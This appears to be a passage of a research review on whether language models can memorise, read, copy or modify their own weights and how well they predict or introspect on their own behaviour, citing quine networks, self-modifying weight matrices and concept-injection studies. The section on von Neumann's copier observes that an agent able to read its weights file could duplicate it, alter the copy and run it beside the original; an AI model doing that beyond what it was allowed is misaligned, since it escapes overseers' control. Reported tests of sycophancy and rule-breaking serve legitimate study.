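At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise 3.6 gigabytes. This is less than a quarter of its own file, and it could hold that much of the file only if it memorised nothing else.

The estimate comes from networks in the style of GPT-2, an early language model, with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Applying it to 8 billion weights means extrapolating to a model 400 times larger than the largest one tested. The estimate is also a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the data. However, storing each weight more precisely doesn't close the gap. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32 bits per weight instead of 16, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, while the file doubled in size.

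Other estimates are similar or lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, based on earlier work. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated what transformers can store because the training was tuned too little and stopped too soon. They looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of up to 49,920 made-up facts, and found that its width had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This does not get around the limit, because their networks had a separate table row for every person or thing in the facts, and for the largest set this table held 99% of the weights. Counting every weight, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for the six largest sets, with signs of levelling off. At that rate, an 8-billion-weight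 model would have room for about 2 gigabytes.

These figures rule out an exact second copy, but not a rough one. Morris and colleagues note that engineers can compress language models to fewer than 2 bits per weight and keep much of their usefulness. At that size, a copy of the 8-billion-weight model would take up less than 2 gigabytes, which is within the model's estimated capacity of 3.6 gigabytes. But the copy could use as much as half of that capacity, and ordinary training does not reward storing it.

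The calculation also treats the weights as outside data that the model has to memorise, although the model's file already contains them. A network that could read its own weights would not need a second copy. The more basic obstacle is access, which depends on the network's design and the tools around it.

### Writing the weights out

A tool could open the weights file and put the numbers into an agent's prompt as text, where the agent could read them like any other input, but there are too many to fit. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, like that of the Olmo 3-style network described earlier, each token can encode at most 16.6 bits, slightly more than one 16-bit weight. Even with the most efficient code, the 8-billion-weight model would need about 7.7 billion tokens. Ordinary decimal digits would take several times as many.

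Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can take in 1 million tokens at once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At one token per weight, the smaller model's weights would fill that window 8,000 times. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) gives the longest single answer as 128,000 tokens, so writing out all the weights would take 62,500 answers. This would take about two and a half years at the 103 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis lists, and would cost $320,000 at $40 per million tokens. Even a single attention grid from one layer of the Olmo 3-style network has 1,536 × 1,536 = 2,359,296 weights, more than twice what the window holds.

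So a model cannot look at all of its weights at once. It can still use a summary, such as the one-page design specification, a list of the layers that changed most during training, or a researcher's account of what one part does. It can also work through the file piece by piece. A short program can open a 16-gigabyte file, compare it with an earlier version and print the ten grids that differ most, so the model has to read only ten lines.

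### Training a network on its own weights

Training a model to recite its own weights is difficult because training changes them. Suppose one weight is 0.50 and the model, when asked for it, answers 0.30. The training algorithm adjusts the network to bring the answer closer to 0.50, but the adjustment may also move the weight itself to 0.48. By the time the model has learned to answer 0.50, that answer is out of date. A developer could write out the new weights and train the model again, but that would change them again.

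A quine is a program that prints its own code, and Chang and Lipson tried to build a neural network that outputs its own weights. The process succeeds only if it reaches a set of weights for which every weight the network outputs is already correct.

If the last layer of a network has A inputs and B outputs, it contains A × B weights. Whenever A is greater than 1, that is more than the B numbers the network can output at once. Chang and Lipson therefore had the network output one weight at a time, with the input specifying which one. A language model could get around the problem in a similar way, because it writes one token at a time.

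Their network had 20,100 trainable weights. Its error was the sum, over all the weights, of the squared difference between the network's answer and the true value:

L = Σ ( f(c) − θ_c )²

Here c is the position of a weight, θ_c is its value and f(c) is the network's prediction of that value. Before training, L was 90.16. The best standard training method reduced it to 32.10, which left an average error of 0.040. Chang and Lipson reduced L much further by alternating ordinary training with a step they called regeneration, in which they replaced every weight with the network's prediction of it. After ten rounds, L was 0.86 and the average error was 0.0065.

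Regeneration without training quickly drove all the weights to zero. A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every input, so it is a perfect quine that describes its own weights exactly but can't do anything else.

The quine also left out part of itself. The input needs a separate slot for each of the 20,100 weights, and connecting those slots to the network takes about two million more numbers. Chang and Lipson set these numbers at random, kept them fixed and did not require the network to reproduce them.

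Chang and Lipson then trained a slightly larger version, with 21,100 weights, to recognise handwritten digits as well as reproduce itself. It classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on the digits. The network's description of itself improved briefly, then got steadily worse as training favoured the digits. They conclude that copying itself used a significant part of the network's capacity. The network was tiny, so the result doesn't show how much a large language model would lose.

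Small errors in a copy also matter if the copy has to make further copies. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) describes how these quines lost the ability to do their other task after some generations. Randazzo and colleagues (2021) made copying more stable by training networks to correct small errors and by copying some weights exactly.

Pedersen and colleagues take a different approach, in which an ordinary program makes an exact copy of a parent network and the parent generates random changes to add to the copy. To generate them, the parent receives a diagram of its own architecture, with a learned list of numbers for each part, but not a readout of its weights. The networks that score best on a task become the next parents. In one test, each network produced a controller that balanced a pole on a moving cart. After 600 generations, the researchers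 swapped left and right, and the population recovered nearly all of its performance within a few generations. Selection by score allowed these networks to improve by changing their own weights without understanding them.

### Networks that can read or change their own weights

Ordinary networks can't read their weights because nobody has built a connection for it. In 1993 Schmidhuber, in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, described a network that has one. Every weight has an address in binary digits, which would need 33 digits for 8 billion weights. Some of the network's outputs spell out an address, and a special input then receives the value stored there:

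val = Σ g( ‖ana − adr(w)‖² ) × w

The sum runs over all the weights w. The requested address is ana, and adr(w) is the address of a particular weight. The function g is close to 1 when the two match and close to 0 otherwise, so val is almost exactly the value of the requested weight. A second set of outputs gives the address of a weight to change, and one more output, Δ, determines by how much:

new w = w + Δ × g( ‖mod − adr(w)‖² )

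Here mod is the address of the weight to be changed. The network also receives its own errors as further inputs. In principle, it can therefore learn a new rule for changing its weights, including the weights that carry out the rule.

Schmidhuber called this a thought experiment and reported no trained network. His method for training such a network needs storage that grows with the square of the number of weights. It would have to store about 400 million numbers for a network the size of the first quine, and 64 billion billion for a model with 8 billion weights. The network would also have to learn what to do with the values it read, because the design includes no explanation of them.

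Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version without addresses. At each step, their grid of weights W turns the input into an answer and three further items: a key k, a query q and a rate r between 0 and 1. The key picks out which of the grid's responses to change, and the query is used to find a new response. Leaving out some rescaling, the update is

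old = Wk, new = Wq, W ← W + r (new − old) ⊗ k.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which produces a grid of changes, one for each weight. The update moves the weight grid's response to k from the old value towards the new one. The network uses the grid's responses to change the weights, and never reads them as separate numbers. Ordinary training sets only the starting weights, which also encode the rule for changing them.

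Irie and colleagues trained this network on six video games together and tested it on new levels. It scored 20.0 on a combined scale, compared with 15.3 for the same design without self-modification. A related network, in which one set of weights changes another but stays fixed itself, scored 18.6, so most of the gain did not require a network that could change all of its own weights. The researchers found the changes hard to interpret. They observed that the rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, but could say little else about how the network was modifying itself.

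The changes disappeared at the end of each game episode, when the weights returned to their starting values. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, which counts only lasting changes as self-improvement, this is adaptation.

Researchers have since used the idea in larger designs. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) replaces the attention step of a transformer with the self-modifying grid. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model called Hope, in which several parts update themselves as text arrives and generate their own targets for the updates. Such updates can become unstable, so *VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the idea to images, has to limit the size of each step.

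### Copying without understanding

Ordinary programs have no trouble describing themselves. Chang and Lipson give this example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap in it. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly these two lines. The program uses the same text twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as material to insert, so it doesn't need to contain a copy of itself that contains another copy, and so on forever.

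The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind in 1938, known as the recursion theorem. Let Q be any computable procedure that takes the text of a program and some other input. Then there is a program e such that, for every input y,

e(y) = Q(e, y).

In other words, e behaves as if Q had received the full text of e as input. Q might count the letters in that text, send it to another computer or search it for slow steps. The theorem guarantees only that the text is available, so any understanding of it has to come from Q. If Q just counts letters, then e has a complete description of itself but extracts only the length.

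The theorem shows only that such programs exist, so it does not give a trained network access to its own weights. But a language model and its scaffold together are a program on an ordinary computer, and the scaffold can open the weights file.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann found a similar solution for machines that build copies of themselves. His machine exists on an imaginary grid of cells, each of which can be in one of 29 states and changes according to fixed rules. It has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The constructor reads the tape and builds what it describes. The copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier reproduces whatever is on it. The same copier would also work on the tape of a different machine.

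A language model's weights file is like the tape. An agent with permission to read the file could duplicate all 16 gigabytes with one command, without loading any weights into its context window or knowing what any of them do. It could then use tools to change the copy, run it beside the original and keep whichever scored higher.

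## How well language models predict their own behaviour

A model that cannot read its own weights may still be able to predict its own behaviour. If it could reliably identify which subjects it gets wrong, or when it gives in to pressure, it could use that information to choose where to start improving. Researchers have asked whether a model has privileged access to such facts, or whether an outsider with the same evidence could predict its behaviour equally well.

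### Comparing a model with an outside predictor

A model can predict its own behaviour accurately without privileged access to itself. For example, it may correctly predict that it will answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France, but any competent model would predict the same. To test for privileged access, researchers train model A and model B on the same record of A's behaviour, then have both predict what A will do in new cases. If A does better, it may be drawing on information that B lacks. The researchers also need to reverse the roles, because A might be better at predicting any model.

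Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on models from OpenAI and Meta. They fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's Llama 70B on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour. One question quoted a prompt asking for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and asked what the second character of Llama's response would be. If Llama would respond "Togo", the correct answer is "o". Other questions asked whether its response would be an even number, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. Llama had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama, and tested both models on kinds of task not included in the training.

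Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

Llama also became better at predicting how often it would give different responses, even though its training examples gave only its most likely response to each prompt. For example, if it would name "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, an ideal predictor would give "a" as the second character 70% of the time. On one such task, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual percentages from 23.0 points to 8.7. Training another model on Llama's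 behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3 points.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from a Claude model. They did not train it on any questions about its new behaviour. On prompts where its responses had changed, it predicted the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. On this account, the earlier layers compute the response as usual, and later layers pick out the property being predicted, such as the response's second character. This could work without any knowledge of why the model responds as it does.

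The effect had limits. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-3.5, an older model, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points better than outsiders did. The models could not predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, and they failed to detect when their own answers were biased towards a stated opinion. The training also did not consistently improve their results on other tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

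### Similarity between models

Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in predicting Llama's behaviour could have a simpler cause. Models with similar training behave similarly, so a model may predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and Llama is most similar to itself. To rule this out, researchers need to compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those made by another model that closely resembles it.

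Song, Mahowald and Hu designed the study in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) around this problem. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Some had the same design and training but different random starting weights.

Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probability P that the model gives to each sentence:

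direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which of two sentences was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should follow those probabilities more closely than they follow a nearly identical model's.

Models with similar probabilities were somewhat better at predicting each other's, but after the researchers allowed for similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting its own. Within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, on a scale where 0 means two sets of numbers are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step. The models understood the task well enough, since they mostly chose the grammatical sentence by either measure.

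In a second experiment, the models were asked which of two words should come next in a text. Some texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which have no correct continuation that would make the models agree. Again, the models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage because they fine-tuned their models for the task and did not control for similarity between models. But Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning themselves, so their study doesn't show whether training could give a model an advantage over a nearly identical one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which mainly concerns whether models can detect altered activations, offers an explanation that fits both results, which is that a model predicts itself better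 because its predictions and its behaviour draw on the same learned concepts. This would not require the model to monitor its own processing.

A self-improving system could easily replace this kind of advantage, because a sibling model or an earlier version with much the same training might predict the system's behaviour almost as well as the system itself does.

### Strangers to Themselves

Both studies asked about a model's response to a single prompt, but to find its own weaknesses, a model would need to know how it behaves across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with nine sets of behavioural tests, on topics including knowledge, demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. The 12 entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with those three each run with and without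 reasoning.

Blandfort and Pawar divided each set of tests into conditions and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly and a user then insisted on a different answer. Each school or professional subject was a condition, and the rate was how often the model abandoned its correct answer. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that gave the same prediction for every condition scored zero.

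The questions varied in the information they included and in their subject. Some asked about "you", others about capable AI agents in general. The table gives the average correlation with the target model's measured behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Information available | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
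| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | No questions to any model | +0.53 |

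A model's account of itself was almost useless when it was given only a description rather than the exact test items. Seeing the items helped, but asking about AI agents in general (+0.28) worked about as well as asking the model about itself (+0.24). The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no evidence that the general question is better, or that addressing the model as "you" drew on any detectable extra knowledge.

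The +0.35 figure overstates how much better outsiders are, because it averages several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses each model's answers separately. These correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. If models were describing themselves in particular, the gap should be much larger.

Their poor results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing distinctive to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model, using

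specific share = 1 − (r/c)².

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given measurement noise. The share was about 0.04 for knowledge, because most models do poorly on the same subjects. It was about 0.97 for one test of agents under pressure to break company rules. The models' self-reports were weak even where there was a lot to know.

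The self-reports of the three most capable models were not clearly more accurate than those of the smaller ones. On four tests that allowed a fair comparison, they scored only 0.02 higher, with a margin of error from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Elsewhere, Blandfort and Pawar found some sign that models have information specific to themselves. Models' predictions based on the exact test items added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models, mainly for demographic bias and sycophancy, although some of it may have come from a better general understanding of the items.

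Models predicted better behaviour when the question asked about "you" than when it asked about AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted a rate for themselves that was 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. A system that relied on such predictions to choose what to fix would therefore tend to miss its worst behaviours.

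Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn what AI assistants are like from text about them, and that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

### Results in favour of self-knowledge

Other studies give a more favourable picture. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks that models attempt without special training. In the first two, a model predicts a particular word of its next answer, or the conclusion it will reach about an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step. In the third, it identifies which of several similar questions led to one of its answers. In the fourth, it writes ten clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model tries to guess.

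On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time). But Naphade and colleagues did not test whether a nearly identical model would do as well. In the clue task, such a model would have an advantage because it shares the same word associations, whether or not it has any self-knowledge.

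In the dilemma task, GPT-5.2 predicted the outcome of its own later reasoning, and this prediction was much closer to that outcome than its immediate answer to the dilemma was. This could reflect self-knowledge, or the request to imagine careful reasoning could itself have produced a more careful answer. No other model made the same prediction for comparison, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

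Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided the problem of shared general knowledge by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented a shopping task for each of 100 characters, so that Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats. Every option had five features, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each feature a random importance m between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher total

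m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ + m₄x₄ + m₅x₅,

where x₁ to x₅ are the option's scores on the five features. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of these choices without stating the importance figures. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature. The models' answers correlated with the figures behind their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

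Fine-tuning the models on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved their reports on choices for new characters, where they relied on preferences they already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that a model can correctly state a pattern it learned from examples, but it is unclear whether it does so by examining itself. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training the models to act on the preferences may also have taught them to describe those preferences. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that, in that case, a model could be recalling a stored fact about its preferences rather than observing how it makes a decision.

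Betley and colleagues found a similar ability in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models could then report that they were risk-seeking or risk-averse, although no example had said so. Models trained to write insecure code also described their code as insecure. Song and colleagues suggest instead that text from the original training may already link unsafe code with people admitting that they write it, so learning to write such code could make the admission more likely.

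Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations instead of direct predictions. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Another model then predicted how it would judge a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. Their measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

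gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, a model's own explanations produced gains of 0.11 to 0.37. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were more capable.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But they matched the models only on the answer they gave, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons. A similar model with the same reasons might explain the target's behaviour as well as the target does. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were also badly wrong, leading every predictor to the wrong conclusion. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 said it had chosen not to swerve because it avoided active intervention, but it did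 swerve when the researchers swapped the victims' genders.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between predicting a single response and describing a general tendency. Blandfort and Pawar trained four newer models in a similar way to Binder and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its score for reports about its general behaviour hardly changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern.

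Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible but untested reason. When a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain much of what determines its response, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to report this. But no single forward pass contains a tendency to give in to pressure across hundreds of conversations. The weights can produce this tendency without storing how often it occurs. Training can add that information, but the model then learns only that particular fact.

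This also helps explain the results of Plunkett and colleagues. They asked about preferences they had just trained into a model with thousands of consistent examples, whereas Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked about habits models had picked up across all of their training. Still, the models also improved on preferences they already had, which suggests that the skill is not confined to newly trained ones.

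The choice of outside model also matters. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. They also trained each model on the other's record, and in both cases the outside model predicted as well as the model itself. The result may not apply to larger models, because both have about 8 billion weights and Binder and colleagues had found almost no self-prediction advantage in their weakest model. By contrast, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which a model needed much less training data to explain itself than another model needed to explain it. Testing a very similar outside model would show how much of that reduction it could match.

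Training a model on its own record can also change the behaviour it is learning to predict, because the same weights produce both the behaviour and the prediction. An outside predictor does not have this problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B to predict its tendency to agree. Its predictions then correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour but only 0.85 with its new behaviour. Gemma 4 31B changed less, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour about equally well. Measuring the new behaviour and retraining might only change it again, just as training networks to output their own weights changed those weights.

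### Finding weaknesses by prediction or by measurement

A self-improving system would mainly use this knowledge to find its weaknesses and decide what to work on. The knowledge test in Blandfort and Pawar's study, in which models predicted which academic subjects they would do badly in, comes closest to this use. Predictions from a description had a correlation of only +0.06 with the actual scores, and predictions from the exact questions had a correlation of +0.43. The average scores of other models had a correlation of +0.83, so they were a better guide to a model's weak subjects than its own predictions.

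It could also just take the test. The study used 20 questions for each of 57 subjects, 1,140 in all, which a model can answer quickly. The accuracy of such a measurement depends on the number of questions n and the true success rate p, with a typical error of

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

If a system's success rate is 70%, the standard error of its measured rate is about 10 percentage points with 20 questions and 2 points with 500. The system can therefore measure its success rate more accurately by answering more questions, without any special insight into itself.

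A model might predict perfectly that it will answer "B" to a question, but finding out that "B" is wrong requires checking it against an answer key. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that complete self-improvement without outside support probably requires introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation. But they also note that models revising their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and that current self-improving systems rely on external tests.

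Self-prediction would be most valuable where measurement is slow, expensive or dangerous. For example, a developer can't easily run thousands of month-long projects to learn how an agent behaves near the end of them. The evidence for self-knowledge is weak there too. On the test of agents under pressure to break company rules, models saw the opening of each task and predicted their own behaviour, but their predictions had a correlation of only +0.11 with what they did. This may be partly because long interactions are hard for anyone to forecast.

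For shorter tasks, experiments can reveal both a weakness and its cause. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated investigator that looks for odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt and counts how often the behaviour recurs. It found that Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts. Gemma had been relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. Each such investigation costs about $1 to $2 with a leading model.

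The researchers also had a large Qwen model investigate its own behaviour in this way, at less than a tenth of that cost. It used the same method an outsider would use, and the results gave it thousands of tested examples to train on.

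## How well language models detect their own internal states and weight changes

A model that predicts its own behaviour poorly might still detect what is happening in its network while it processes a prompt. Asking the model is a weak test, because it can imitate the many descriptions of people's thoughts in its training text. To check its answers, researchers need to know independently what the activations contain, and one way to know is to put something there themselves.

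### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using a technique he calls concept injection. He first found numbers to represent a concept, such as bread. He gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations in one layer just before it answered. From these he subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

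v = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

The result, v, is a vector (a list of numbers) that reflects bread and not the general form of the request. While the model processed a different prompt, he added this vector to the activations in the same layer:

h ← h + αv.

Here h is the list of activations for one token, and α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt text stays the same. It explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.

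A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could write a few words about bread, read them back and infer that bread was the injected concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, did best of the nine public Claude models Lindsey tested. They succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. The public models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

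The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones took over its response. After an injection of "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. After "ocean", it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

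In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer. When he asked about the word, Opus 4.1 normally described it as an accident. But if he had also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations, and tampering with them made it false.

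Lindsey sets four requirements for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. The state must affect the report through processing inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, such as that it is thinking about bread, rather than just being inclined to say "bread". Lindsey had only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement, and he warns that they may invent the other details they give about their experience.

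### Yes-bias and tests of location

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that this bias explained all the apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, which tended towards "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey had checked for this by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

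Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter controls on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Some of their questions closely resembled the one about injected thoughts, but the answer was obviously no. At one setting, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time. It also answered "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many injection layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. At other layers, it claimed to have received one clearly more often than it made any of these false claims, so a bias toward answering "yes" explains only some of the effect.

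A test can avoid the problem by not asking a yes-or-no question. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which one they had altered. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also picked the stronger of two injections 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the vectors into later layers.

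These results are impressive only if the location is hard to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a linear probe to check this. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts the altered sentence from a weighted sum of the activations. They tested nine sentences on versions of Olmo 3 32B saved at different points in its training. The model answered from the same activations as the probe.

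| Stage of training | Linear probe | The model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when all the weights were random. The architecture alone therefore carries a trace of the injection forward to later tokens, and training only has to teach the model to read it. The model's ability to detect injections is also fragile. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. If a model can find an altered sentence, some information about its activations reaches its answer, but the model might be unable to report anything less obvious.

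### How the network produces a report

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected thoughts. The paper uses an interpretability tool that breaks a layer's activity into features, patterns that tend to respond to particular kinds of input. Some features in the later layers, called gates, push the model towards answering "No" when someone asks about an injected thought. Features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, become more active when an injected vector is present and suppress the gates, so the model can report a detection.

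Two experiments tested this account. Resetting the gates to their normal values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into a run with no injection led the model to claim it detected one in up to 25.1% of trials. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each contributing a little, and no small group of them was essential.

Macar and colleagues also argue against a simple yes-bias. If injections worked only by pushing the activations in a "yes" direction, reversing a vector should push them towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected, calculated the difference between the two vectors, and injected both this difference and its opposite. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection.

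The ability to detect injections came from the later stages of training. Gemma without those stages reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a version of Olmo, reliable detection first appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and the pairs did not need to cover any particular subject.

This training also seems to suppress some reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in that training, with no false reports. So Lindsey's 20% may understate what a model could report with suitable training.

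*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation of functions in three smaller models. The researchers injected a vector representing a concept at one of ten words and asked the model for its position, with "none" as another option. Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 66% across the models, though the researchers had kept only the concepts that were easiest to locate. One group of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, influenced whether the model reported a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected these later heads to a different word, the models most often reported that word instead.

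The two studies differ on which components matter. In Gemma 3 27B, switching off entire attention layers had little effect on detection, which depended mostly on the feed-forward layers that process each token separately. Since the studies used different tasks and models, networks may have several ways of producing such reports.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials, but named the concept correctly in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it, but an injection of "justice" or "dust" was also likely to produce "apple".

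Even some correct answers may not involve recognition. Injecting the vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread, so it may eventually say the word for that reason alone. Consistent with this, correct names took more tokens to appear than wrong ones, and they became much rarer when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the response began. Macar and colleagues also found that detecting a concept and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms.

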